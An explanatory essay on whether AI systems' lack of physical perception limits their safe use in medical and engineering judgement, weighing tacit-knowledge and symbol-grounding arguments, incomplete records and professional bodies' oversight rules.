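# Does AI's lack of physical perception limit its safe use in expert professional judgement?

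## The argument and its parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give opinions on questions that licensed professionals used to answer alone, such as what is wrong with a patient, which treatment to start, or whether a set of structural drawings is consistent. Professional bodies have generally insisted that a qualified person stay in charge. In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) set out policies that make physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop." The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) rules out AI as a replacement for a licensed engineer's judgement.

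Professionals give several reasons for this position, including the intuitive one that the machine has never seen, touched or handled the thing it judges. KevinMD's *The sensing gap* (2026) offers doctors a script for patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis. The doctor says aloud that the skin is neither pale nor clammy, and that pressing on the chest wall reproduces the exact pain, a finding no AI can obtain from a distance. Takahashi's *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (2025) makes the point more carefully. It argues that a language model's performance on a medical case still depends on somebody supplying the relevant history and examination findings, and that the models lack an experienced physician's ability to read demeanour and nonverbal cues.

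In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Expert judgement in high-stakes work uses physical perception, which means taking in the state of the world through senses or sensors: sight, hearing, touch, smell and the feel of one's own movement.
2. Current AI models lack this perception.
3. The lack causes errors that harm people.
4. A human expert can catch those errors.
5. So a human expert must oversee the output, with the authority to check, correct or refuse it before it takes effect.

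Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims that observation could in principle settle, and each might be true in one line of work and false in another. Even the seemingly obvious claim that experts rely on their senses requires measuring how often the senses decide their judgements. *In the Age of AI, Bedside Physical Exam Skills Matter More* (Paulsen, 2026) argues for the physical examination on behalf of Stanford Medicine 25, a group long committed to it, and such advocacy cannot replace that measurement.

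Statement 5, about what safety requires, does not follow from the other four alone. It also depends on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, and on the assumption that no other arrangement, such as a better camera or a longer form for a nurse to fill in, would prevent the same errors.

Two related arguments reach the same conclusion on other grounds. The engineers' statement relies on accountability, training and experience, and does not mention perception. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a similar argument from two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who hold that clinicians must continue to accept risk and own the outcome, however accurate AI becomes. Popat and Aziz (2026), in *What AI Cannot Do*, argue that patients come to a doctor partly because they are frightened, and that a person who pulls up a chair and listens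 gives them comfort that information does not. Both arguments would still apply to a machine with perfect eyes and hands, but they are easy to confuse with the argument from perception. For example, Popat and Aziz also say that AI cannot recognise the fear behind a patient's smile, which is a claim about perception that evidence about bedside manner will not settle.

### What a model receives when someone asks about a case

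A language model learns mainly by predicting text. During training, a program feeds it enormous quantities of writing and adjusts its numerical settings so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, a commentary by a physician, gives the example of pneumonia. In the medical literature, the word "pneumonia" reliably follows certain patterns, such as a fever together with a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, and a model that has learned those patterns can match a new patient's symptoms to them much as a doctor does.

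When someone asks about a case, the model receives the text of the question, the conversation so far, and any part of the record that the user pastes in or the hospital's software attaches. The record is the written account of the case, such as a chart, a report, a transcript or a set of drawings. The model produces its answer from that text and the settings it learned in training. Some systems can also search databases or the web, which adds more text but doesn't let them observe the patient.

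The commentary describes a father whose toddler has had a fever for two days and keeps pulling at one ear. He types this into a chatbot, which replies that an ear infection is likely. That may well be right, but the father chose which facts to give. If the child is also unusually limp and he does not think to mention it, the chatbot cannot take it into account. It can ask follow-up questions, which helps, but each reply still depends on what the father notices and how he describes it.

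According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Transforming Structural Engineering*, tools already on the market let an engineer upload a reinforcement schedule and a set of shop drawings (the fabricator's detailed plans) and ask for a first cross-check. The software only compares the documents with each other, so the check doesn't show whether the steel in the finished building matches either of them.

A multimodal model also takes images, sound or video as input, which software converts into numbers that the model can process alongside the words. The father could send it a photograph of his child, and the engineer a photograph of the beam. Premise 2, that current models lack physical perception, is therefore too broad. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, counts the more accurate and complete reading of medical images as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and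 cites randomised trials in support. Kolata (2026), in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, reports that doctors recognise that chatbots read scans better than many of their colleagues do. A narrower version of the premise remains. A model that works from a scan or a snapshot receives only what somebody pointed a sensor at, from the angle and at the moment that person chose, and it cannot press on the sore place to see what happens.

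### A feverish child and a cracked beam

Suppose a doctor reads the chart of a feverish child. Her pulse and breathing are normal for a fever, her parents report an earache, and nothing suggests more than a passing infection. Then the doctor walks in and the child looks unwell. She lies too still, her colour is poor, and she takes no interest in the doctor, who decides not to send her home. A language model with only the chart would have had good reason to be reassuring, because it would have lacked the on-scene evidence that changed the doctor's mind. On-scene evidence means facts that someone present can perceive but that are missing from the record.

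The engineering parallel is a beam that has cracked on site, although its drawings contain no mistakes. A model that checks the dimensions and calculations in those drawings correctly passes them.

Something similar happened on the Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi. The bridge closed on 11 May 2021 after inspectors on a routine visit found a partial fracture in a tension member supporting one of the arch spans, according to *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021), a report by the engineering firm WJE. ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication* attributes the fracture to how the beam was made, so checking the design alone could hardly have revealed it.

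The rest of the bridge's story is less favourable to those who want an expert on the scene. The fracture was visible in images from as early as 2016, but Arkansas transport department inspectors failed to report it in several annual inspections. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* adds that a contractor's drone filmed the crack in May 2019. A few months later, a state inspector with fifteen years at the agency noted no problem with the beams, and he noted none the next year either. He later blamed safety concerns about the inspection equipment, an explanation the department rejected. Federal bridge rules in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, define a "hands-on" inspection as one within arm's length of the part, but being that close doesn't ensure that an inspector will notice a crack. For years, neither the images of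 this crack nor the inspections led to action.

An overseer can also miss the crack simply because they never visit the site. The Institution of Structural Engineers advises firms to guard against errors in AI-produced designs by having a senior engineer review them. This is a sensible way to catch a wrong load or an undersized member, but it won't reveal the cracked beam, because the senior engineer is reading the same drawings as the model. To catch that kind of error, an overseer needs independent access, meaning the ability to examine the case directly and not only through the record or the model's output.

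### Three gaps with three remedies

"The model has never seen or touched it" can mean at least three things, and the remedy depends on which is meant.

The beam is an almost pure example of an evidence gap, where the model lacks on-scene evidence about a particular case. A sensor or a better report closes the gap, and here a photograph of the crack or a sentence from a technician would be enough. The sore chest wall in the KevinMD script is another example. Someone has to press on the chest to produce the finding, but a model can reason from it once somebody types that pressure reproduces the pain. An evidence gap therefore shows that someone or something has to collect facts at the scene. It does not by itself show that the collector must be an expert, let alone that the collector should make the final decision.

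A learning gap arises earlier, during training, because the model forms its general knowledge without bodily experience. Suppose a nurse does record in the chart that the feverish child is limp and pale. The model was trained on many case reports that use those words, but it has never lifted a limp child. People disagree about whether that makes its answer worse. If it does, the problem affects every case the model handles, so a camera in this child's room will not fix it. The remedy would be different training, perhaps on video or robot movements.

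Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, argues that engineers develop judgement when field conditions differ from their design assumptions, and when they stay with structures long enough to see how they age and fail. He worries that young engineers who hand their early work to software lose that exposure. If he is right, the engineers expected to supply the physical experience that AI lacks may eventually not have it either.

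A skill gap concerns trained perception or handling that experts cannot fully put into words, one form of what philosophers call tacit knowledge. An anaesthesiologist described an example in The American Interest in 2020. His patient lost consciousness under spinal anaesthesia, and he could not tell whether she had fallen asleep or the drug had spread towards her brain. The brainwave monitor read "borderline". He studied her face, sensed that the sleep was natural, and left her alone, which proved to be right. He can describe some of what he looked for, such as pale cheeks and damp hair, but he calls the difference subtle, and a colleague could hardly use his description as a checklist.

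However, one correct call on a borderline reading cannot show whether he was skilled or lucky, and he admits that he thought another patient's fingers were turning bluer when they were not. His comparison with AI is also hypothetical, since no machine was used in the case. Still, if experts do have such a skill, a system that relies on descriptions will not gain it from a fuller report or more reading. The remedy is either a person who has the skill or a different kind of system, one that learns the distinction from many examples with known outcomes and so does not depend on anyone's description. Lantos thinks such systems already exist, and writes that a machine-learning model can encode the pattern of a senior doctor's intuition as a risk score. But the score can be only as good as the model's inputs, and the evidence gap remains if the doctor's intuition came from the patient's face and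 the model receives only laboratory values.

The case of the feverish child shows a gap in evidence, because the chart left out her stillness and colour, which it could have included. It may also show a gap in skill, to the extent that the doctor's overall impression that she looked ill was more than any note would have conveyed.

### What "safe" means here

Safe use here means a low rate of harmful errors that nobody catches, which is different from a high average score. A model that makes few errors, all on patients whose charts are misleading, may be more dangerous than one that makes many errors any nurse would spot.

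Oversight makes a model safer to use only if the overseer removes more harmful errors than he or she adds. Let *h* be the share of the model's outputs that would cause harm if people acted on them, and *c* the share of those that the overseer catches. Overseers also make mistakes, so let *n* be the share of all outputs that were harmless until the overseer made them harmful. The rate of harm is *h* without oversight and *h*(1 − *c*) + *n* with it, so oversight reduces harm only if *hc* is greater than *n*.

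Premise 4, that a human expert can catch the errors, is thus a claim about *c*. When an error comes from missing on-scene evidence, *c* depends heavily on whether the expert has independent access to that evidence. A doctor who reviews the feverish child's chart from another building has little chance of catching the mistake. The strongest objection to the premise concerns *n*. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having humans correct it is likely to make its performance worse.

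Test scores are weak evidence about any of these quantities. Many medical tests of language models use vignettes, short written cases in which the author has already chosen the relevant findings and put them into words, so the perceptual work is done before the model starts. Takahashi cites a review of 83 studies in which generative models averaged 52.1 per cent accuracy, with no overall advantage over physicians. Those models and that figure are now old, but a better score on the same kind of test would still not show what happens when the chart omits the decisive fact.

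An error can do harm even when somebody catches it. *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* (Hiltzik, 2026) retells the story of a newspaper columnist who gave ChatGPT ten years of data from his Apple Watch. The warning he got about his heart was so dire that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. The visit kept the error from doing more harm, but he had still been frightened and needed an appointment to settle the matter. If ChatGPT had instead falsely reassured a man with heart disease, he would have had no reason to go.

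How low the rate of uncaught harm has to be is a matter of judgement, and it can reasonably vary with the stakes. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year programme in which AI will examine patients and prescribe without direct human oversight, but only for mild to moderate acne. The AMA's own governance framework of October 2026, as summarised in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, would let the degree of oversight vary with the evidence, the system's performance and the risk. On that approach, the "must" in the argument's conclusion is conditional, and a profession could relax it for some tasks while keeping it for others.

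There are four competing views in this argument. The first is that expert understanding needs a body. The second is that an expert must examine the case because the record is incomplete. The third is that AI alone will judge better than supervised AI, and the fourth is that sensors or new architectures will remove the limit. Their supporters disagree on four questions of fact: what a system can learn about the physical world from language alone, what models now perceive through cameras and microphones, how much decisive evidence only a person on the scene can get, and whether human oversight supplies the perception the model lacks.

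## The view that expert understanding needs a body

Someone who holds this view would not be satisfied with a fuller chart for the feverish child, because the view concerns the learning gap and the skill gap. It has little to do with a missing photograph or measurement.

Supporters of this view usually draw on Michael Polanyi on tacit knowledge, Hubert Dreyfus on skill, Stevan Harnad on how symbols get their meaning, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller on what text alone can teach. None of these works is about who should sign off a machine's diagnosis, so anyone who uses them to settle that question has to add the last step of the argument, and often a step or two before it.

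### Polanyi and the X-ray student

Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. They can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without knowing which features they relied on. Someone feeling their way with a stick uses the pressure in their palm to notice the kerb at its tip, and stops noticing the kerb if they concentrate on the palm. Polanyi thought that all skilled knowledge works like this, with people relying on their bodies while hardly noticing them.

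Polanyi's medical example comes from *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A student watches shadows on a fluorescent screen in front of a patient's chest while a radiologist comments on them. At first the student can see almost nothing the radiologist describes. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the scars and signs of disease, which he could not have learned to see from the words alone.

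Applied to professional judgement, the argument is roughly that experts judge partly by clues they cannot list. On this view, those clues don't get into the textbooks and case notes that a language model learns from, so the model lacks part of what the expert relies on, and someone who has that part should check its answers. Extending the argument to AI in general requires a further assumption, that a machine cannot learn what an expert cannot put into words.

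The X-ray student fits that assumption poorly, because he learned from images paired with an expert's comments, which is close to how engineers train an image-reading system. Polanyi's point is much weaker for visual skills once a model has a camera and enough labelled examples. It is stronger for skills of touch, such as feeling a lump, because there are far fewer recordings to learn from.

Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, dispute a different part of the argument, the idea that unwritten knowledge cannot be written down. They ask experts to classify described scenarios as acceptable or not, rather than to explain their reasoning. Twenty yes-or-no factors would produce over a million scenarios, too many to ask about individually, so the method assumes that improving a factor never makes an acceptable scenario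 unacceptable. Once an expert accepts one scenario, any other that is at least as good on every factor also counts as acceptable. The result is a model of the expert's decisions that others can apply without consulting the expert again.

This method works only for factors that have names, and someone must still supply their values. For example, if one factor is whether a child looks unwell, the method can capture how the doctor uses the answer, but she still has to look at the child to get it.

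### Dreyfus and the five stages of skill

Dreyfus wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) against the AI programs of his day, which applied explicit rules to stated facts. He argued that people see a situation from the start in terms of what they need, what their bodies can do and what they are doing, rather than first collecting neutral facts and then working out which ones matter. A program needs rules for what is relevant, then more rules for when those rules apply, and so on without end.

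With his brother Stuart, he later described how adults acquire a skill. The version in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) has five stages:

1. A novice applies rules to features that anyone can identify, as when a learner driver changes gear at a set speed.
2. An advanced beginner also notices things that no rule defines, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A competent performer, faced with too many details, chooses a plan and attends to what bears on it. Having chosen, she feels responsible for how it turns out.
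4. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do.
5. An expert sees what matters and what to do about it, usually without deliberating.

Patricia Benner applied the scheme to nursing in *From Novice to Expert* (1984), so it can directly influence how professionals are trained. The argument for oversight is that the best judgement comes from people who have acted, made mistakes and cared about them. On this view, a machine has done none of these things, so it cannot get beyond competence, and an expert should make the final decision.

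The argument depends on the step from "experts do not follow rules" to "only a living, involved body can do what experts do". The first claim no longer separates people from machines, because a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, does not follow rules that anyone wrote. Dreyfus argued in the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, that such a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs, ways of moving and vulnerability to injury.

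Adding cameras and microphones therefore wouldn't answer his argument, because the system would receive pictures and sounds from the ward but have nothing at stake there. A robot that could press on a sore chest would come closer to answering it, though it still would not get ill or lie awake over a bad decision.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) grants that a text-only model lacks embodied know-how. But he cites work in which brief further training was enough to adapt what such models had learned to controlling a body. On one interpretation, he suggests, the models had already learned from text much of the background that Dreyfus thought they would lack. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that controlling a body in an assigned task is different from noticing, unprompted, that something else in the room matters more.

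That answer is fair, but it narrows Dreyfus's original claim. Kolata's doctors concede that chatbots read scans better than many of their colleagues, so at least some expert-level work does not need a living body. The view is more plausible for judgements where nobody has yet defined the question.

The five stages also apply to the person overseeing the AI. Prevatt's worry about young engineers fits them, since someone who has only ever checked a machine's output may have had little chance to get past the third stage. emlyon business school's *What AI Can't Know?* offers a rival account, in which the part of expertise that machines lack lies in relationships with clients, courts and colleagues.

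### Harnad's Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains one string of characters with more strings of characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work it out, as cryptologists do with codes, but someone with no first language could not. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help. He concluded that symbols cannot get their meaning from other symbols alone. On this view, the output of a symbol-manipulating program means something to us because we supply the meaning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why "text is ungrounded".

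Harnad's remedy starts from perception. A system first has to tell things apart by the patterns they produce on its sensors. Then it has to learn which features reliably identify a category, which he thought neural networks might do, and give that category a name. After that, it can learn new categories from descriptions alone. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

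So a reader doesn't need direct experience of what every word describes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the endless circling from one definition to another stops once a reader already knows enough of the words, but leaves open how large that starting vocabulary must be. Similarly, doctors can recognise a rare rash they have only read about because its description uses colours and textures they have seen.

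The argument supports a conclusion about professional judgement only if a language model has no starting vocabulary at all. In that case, nothing connects its word "clammy" to clammy skin, so its verdict on a patient isn't really about the patient, and someone whose words have that connection must judge.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that there is a way off Harnad's merry-go-round, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. The paper separates five things that researchers call grounding, including links from words to other words, to stored facts and to sensory impressions. Only one of the five, the link between a representation and the thing it is about, provides a way off. Tying the word "dog" to an image of a dog inside the same system only connects one internal state to another.

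They set two conditions for linking a representation to the thing itself. The representation must carry information about the thing through a causal chain. The system must also have acquired, through learning or selection, a function that it can fail to perform, because anything that represents the world must be able to get it wrong.

They argue that text can meet the first condition because the people who wrote it had dealings with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it perfectly well from what others have told them. They point to a later stage of training for the second condition, in which human raters rank a model's answers partly for truthfulness. This gives the model the function of stating facts correctly.

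They also imagine a model trained on recordings from brain implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes. The model would have a vast amount of sensory data but still no direct contact with the world. They conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things.

The best rejoinder uses their own example, since they accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, and that the difference would probably show in what the two models could do. A text model's "clammy" may well refer to clammy skin even if the model has rather little information about it. The raters are also unreliable, because a rater who cannot check an answer may reward one that only sounds true.

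Sensors could in principle meet Harnad's objection. He accepted that a machine would be grounded if it could converse, and could sort, handle and identify things as people do. He warned against adding sensors to a finished symbol system, because the hard part is learning to pick things out. But a multimodal model that learns from images and captions together is closer to what he proposed.

The philosopher John Searle argued that senses would not give a machine understanding. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) restates Searle's view that adding cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", meaning more symbols that the man doesn't understand. This position is more radical than the view that understanding needs a body, but it is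 less useful to the doctor at the bedside, because she can't say that a machine fails to understand for lack of senses if having them would make no difference.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They define understanding as working back from the expression to the intention. A language model, as they define it, trains only on text, which contains expressions but not the intentions behind them. They conclude that it has no way to learn the relation between the two.

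In their illustration, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns of their conversation, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It copes with small talk. When the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then she reports that a bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks and needs a weapon. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and cannot help.

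Like the octopus, the real second castaway could not see the bear, but she could have helped because she had handled sticks and knew what bears do. By the same reasoning, a doctor on the telephone could help where a model could not. The story therefore supports the claim that an adviser must have learned from physical experience, but not the claim that an adviser must be present.

The argument depends on the claim that text contains no usable trace of what people mean by it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, disagree. They think that because people's concepts shaped the text, a learner can work back from the text towards the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

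They also doubt that meaning depends mainly on pointing at objects. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or exist only online, and still be a stamp, because its relations to payment, letters and delivery make it one. A model can learn many of these relations from text. They concede that the octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, and that more sensors would enrich a model's concepts.

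How much that concession weakens their argument depends on the profession. One of their examples is "contract", which people often think of as a piece of paper, although an agreement can outlive the paper. Lawyers use many such words. "Clammy" is more like "coconut", since knowing the word is useful to a doctor mainly if they can recognise clammy skin. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general difficulty. Many different webs of concepts could be internally consistent, so something outside the web has to explain why a system ended up with one that fits our world.

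Bender and Koller themselves accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning if its training adds some kind of grounding data, such as sensor data, to the text, to the extent that those data reflect what people intended. In one of their examples, a model trains on English text and on photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. The model lacks the pairing of words with pictures that training on captioned images supplies.

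They would probably still not expect an AI to learn from a camera feed the way a child learns while growing up. Children learn words largely by paying attention to the same thing as another person, and the paper cites a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers disputes the general premise that a being can genuinely think only if it has at some point been able to sense. Those he quotes on the other side include Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who write that the knowledge of language models "begins and ends with more words". To test the premise, he imagines a being that has never had any senses, or even mental images. It could surely still think about arithmetic, since the thought that one plus one is two does not seem to require senses.

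He then looks for a theory that would rule this out, such as that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, or that all thinking involves the body. He finds good support only for weaker versions, on which some concepts are partly sensory and some thinking involves the body. If the being can also exchange messages in language, it can come to think about water or Barack Obama from what others tell it. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not by itself show that language models can't think, though he does not claim that they do.

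His exceptions matter more for medicine than his conclusion, because a bedside examination depends heavily on the kinds of concepts that a being without senses could not fully grasp. These include *red*, *loud* and *painful*, concepts of bodily action such as walking, and arguably space.

Chalmers thinks an incomplete grasp may still be enough to answer questions. He uses a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. If she reasons perfectly, leaving the room might not enable her to answer any more questions than before. Similarly, he expects a powerful text model to do as well as a multimodal one on written tasks if both receive the same information, with the images spelled out in text. He notes that the text and multimodal versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, usually scored the same or nearly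 the same on standardised tests.

Given this proviso, Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge still applies. The anaesthesiologist who judged that his patient was only asleep could not fully describe what he saw in her face. If nobody has put that difference into words, a text model lacks information that someone who has watched many faces has, and it is in a much worse position than Mary. Exam questions have the same weakness as vignettes, so they can hardly reveal the problem.

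### From not understanding to making dangerous mistakes

Even if one of these arguments shows that a model does not understand the word "limp", it doesn't by itself follow that the model will send the feverish child home. Harnad likewise writes in a footnote that if ungrounded symbol systems can produce all the intelligent performance that AI's builders want, there is "no reason whatsoever" to demand that their symbols have meaning of their own.

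Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a grounded system can be wrong most of the time, as prey animals are when they keep mistaking harmless noises for predators. A false alarm harms the animal much less than a missed predator does.

This view supports a conclusion about safety only if we also assume that, in some high-stakes cases, a system without bodily understanding will give a harmful answer that someone with it would have avoided. Harnad offers some support for this assumption by describing programs that answered questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then turned out not to "know" that a telephone is still there after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. People also have gaps in their knowledge, but not of this kind.

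Those were hand-written programs from before 1990, so they are poor evidence about current models. Bender and Koller made a similar prediction about newer ones. They gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it generated, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult. In their retelling, the castaways might never notice the octopus. That version keeps the claim that the messages mean nothing to the octopus, but drops the prediction that mattered for safety, that the octopus will make revealing mistakes.

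Kovalerchuk and Fegley show how a low error rate might mislead. This matters because a defender can still argue that the mistakes have become rare, even if they are not harmless. They calculate what happens when a model guesses at an expert's unwritten decision rule and gets it slightly wrong. The error rate can approach 100 per cent among the cases the expert would have flagged, while the overall rate stays small. For instance, if ten children in a thousand are seriously ill, a model that misses those ten and gets everyone else right is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The calculation is based on assumed rules, not a count of real errors, and it doesn't depend on whether the model has a body.

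The missing premise can therefore be tested by experiment. If a lack of bodily experience causes errors, they should cluster in cases that depend on physical facts too obvious for anyone to write down, and persist even when the chart is complete.

Overseeing a model that makes errors of this kind would also require someone who has handled patients, though not necessarily the patient in question. If the nurse has written "limp" and "pale" and the model still recommends sending the child home, a doctor who has handled sick children could catch the mistake from the notes, without seeing the child.

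## The view that an expert must examine the case because the record is incomplete

A doctor who has handled sick children can catch a bad recommendation from the notes only if somebody wrote down the decisive fact, and many practitioners worry about the cases in which nobody did. They make no claim about minds or meaning. They can accept that a model reasons well from the record and still say that a trained person has to examine the case, because the record leaves out much of what that person would notice.

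In September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *Doctors push back*). A practitioner who believes an expert must examine the patient would ask what the AI is informed about, because a model may have more medical information than any doctor but less information about a particular patient than the nurse who took her temperature.

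### What practitioners notice

In a speech to the AMA, reported by Garvey in *AI cannot—and must not—replace the physician’s caring touch*, the Stanford physician Abraham Verghese argued for the bedside examination. He described a study of doctors' stories about oversights in the physical examination that had led to harm, such as a late diagnosis. Most of these errors happened because nobody had examined the patient, yet he said that "every drop-down box is filled" in the electronic chart.

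Stories that doctors choose to share can't show how common such errors are. They also concern human doctors who had the patient in front of them, so they are better evidence for examining patients than for having a human sign off. Verghese's remark about the boxes is more troubling for anyone who relies on a record, because it means a chart can contain findings from an examination that never took place.

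As a medical student, Natasha Chida, who now directs a training programme for doctors at Johns Hopkins, saw a woman with abdominal pain and constipation and diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. She did not notice that the woman was staring at the floor. Her supervisor asked the woman the same questions, then looked at her face and gently told her that she seemed worried. The woman's sister had just learned she had advanced colon cancer, and the woman feared that she had it too. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) grants that AI reasons well from what it receives, including facial expressions, but objects that it "cannot decide what deserves attention before data exist."

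The story is better evidence about care than about diagnosis. The supervisor still thought irritable bowel syndrome the most likely explanation, so the student had been right. The sister's cancer mattered medically because it affected the patient's future screening, but a routine question about family history would probably have revealed it. Seeing the patient's face gave the supervisor a reason to ask, and otherwise the patient might have gone home correctly diagnosed but still afraid.

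Adam Rodman co-wrote a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed emergency patients from their records, so he has less reason than most to play down what models can do. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers stressed that the model used text alone, while clinicians also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Rodman told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are very good at questioning a patient and at combining information "that a physician curates". He did not think they were good at the rest of the investigation, in which he examines the patient, hears hesitation in a voice and calls other people who might know something.

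*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, in the newsletter You Can Know Things, similarly points out that the model in the study did not interview or examine anyone, or decide which tests to order. The model's score, like a score on vignettes, therefore partly reflects work that people had already done.

Engineers can make the same argument about site visits. Drawings show what the designer intended, and sometimes what the builder reported afterwards. Suppose a plumber cuts a notch in a floor joist to make room for a pipe. Nobody updates the drawings, because the plumber doesn't think of the notch as a structural change. A model that checks the drawings will treat the joist as intact, but an engineer who goes under the floor for another reason may see the notch. Prevatt's case for field experience rests on mismatches like this one. However, the engineer has to visit before the ceiling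 goes up and hides the joist.

### What a blank in a chart note can mean

A record holds what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down. When nobody notices a sign, the record usually contains no mark to show that anything is missing. This is a selection problem, because the facts that reach the model are a sample that people have chosen, and the model can't see how they chose it. Here is an invented chart note:

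> Woman, 67. Fever and low back pain for two days. Urine test suggests infection. Abdomen soft. Plan: antibiotics by mouth, home today.

A urine infection that has spread to a kidney would explain all of this, and so would a much rarer infection beside the spine. The spinal infection can press on the nerves to the legs and leave the patient unable to walk if it is treated late. Weak legs would point to the spinal infection, but the note contains nothing about her legs.

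The doctor may have tested the patient's legs, found them strong and not recorded it, or nobody may have tested them. The doctor may also have seen her push herself out of the chair with her arms and assumed the cause was a sore back. The note would be identical in all three cases, so a model that has only the note cannot tell whether weakness was absent or nobody looked for it.

A note that doesn't mention a patient's legs is more reassuring if people reliably check for weakness and record it. Let *p* be the share of such patients who have weak legs, whether or not anyone recorded it, and *r* the chance that somebody notices and records the weakness when it is present. Assume that nobody records weakness that isn't there, and that nobody records normal legs. The probability that a patient has weak legs, given that the note does not mention them, is then *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

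Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 per cent. If staff catch and record nine in ten cases of weakness, a blank lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If they catch and record half, it lowers it to about 5 per cent. If nobody ever checks, the probability stays at 10 per cent. A model could learn a typical value of *r* from thousands of old charts, provided that someone later established which patients had been weak, but it could not learn from this note whether this doctor had checked for weakness.

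A filled-in box can be worse than a blank one, because a reader may mistake a default for a finding. If a hospital's software enters "legs: normal" unless somebody changes it, the entry carries no more information than a blank, but a reader will probably assume that someone examined the legs. Even a true entry can be ambiguous. Kolata reports that, according to a doctor named Schwamm, a patient who says "dizzy" or describes an arm as "dead" can mean several things until someone examines the patient.

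In this example, a good model would probably ask whether anyone has tested for leg weakness, because it is a textbook warning sign in someone with fever and back pain. The selection problem is harder to solve when a sign is unrelated to the complaint. Suppose the woman has a hand-shaped bruise on her upper arm. Nothing in the note gives the model a reason to ask about bruises, but a doctor who rolls up her sleeve to take her blood pressure may see it.

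A doctor who has only the note is no better placed than the model.

### What professional bodies and laws require

Most professional rules on AI do not require anyone to examine the case, and they give other reasons for keeping a human in charge. This suggests that the incomplete record is not the main reason for those rules.

*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework the AMA released in August 2026, lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology and advancing the profession. The AMA argues that patients will continue to rely on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability". The framework does not mention the physical examination, or seeing or touching a patient, although the AMA had given Verghese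 a platform to argue for these.

AMA's *Prioritizing humanity*, an undated essay, comes closer to this view. It argues that AI can't be expected to predict well where data are scarce, so human judgement has to fill the gaps. But it leaves out the most important step here, which is that the expert must examine the case. A doctor can fill a gap by examining the patient or by guessing from experience.

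The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds in a 2024 position paper that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning, not replace it, and that its use must conform to medical ethics. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, accepts in a statement adopted in Porto in October 2025 that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability" (WMA, 2025). Its announcement of the policy, *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, also appeals to empathy and professional ethics.

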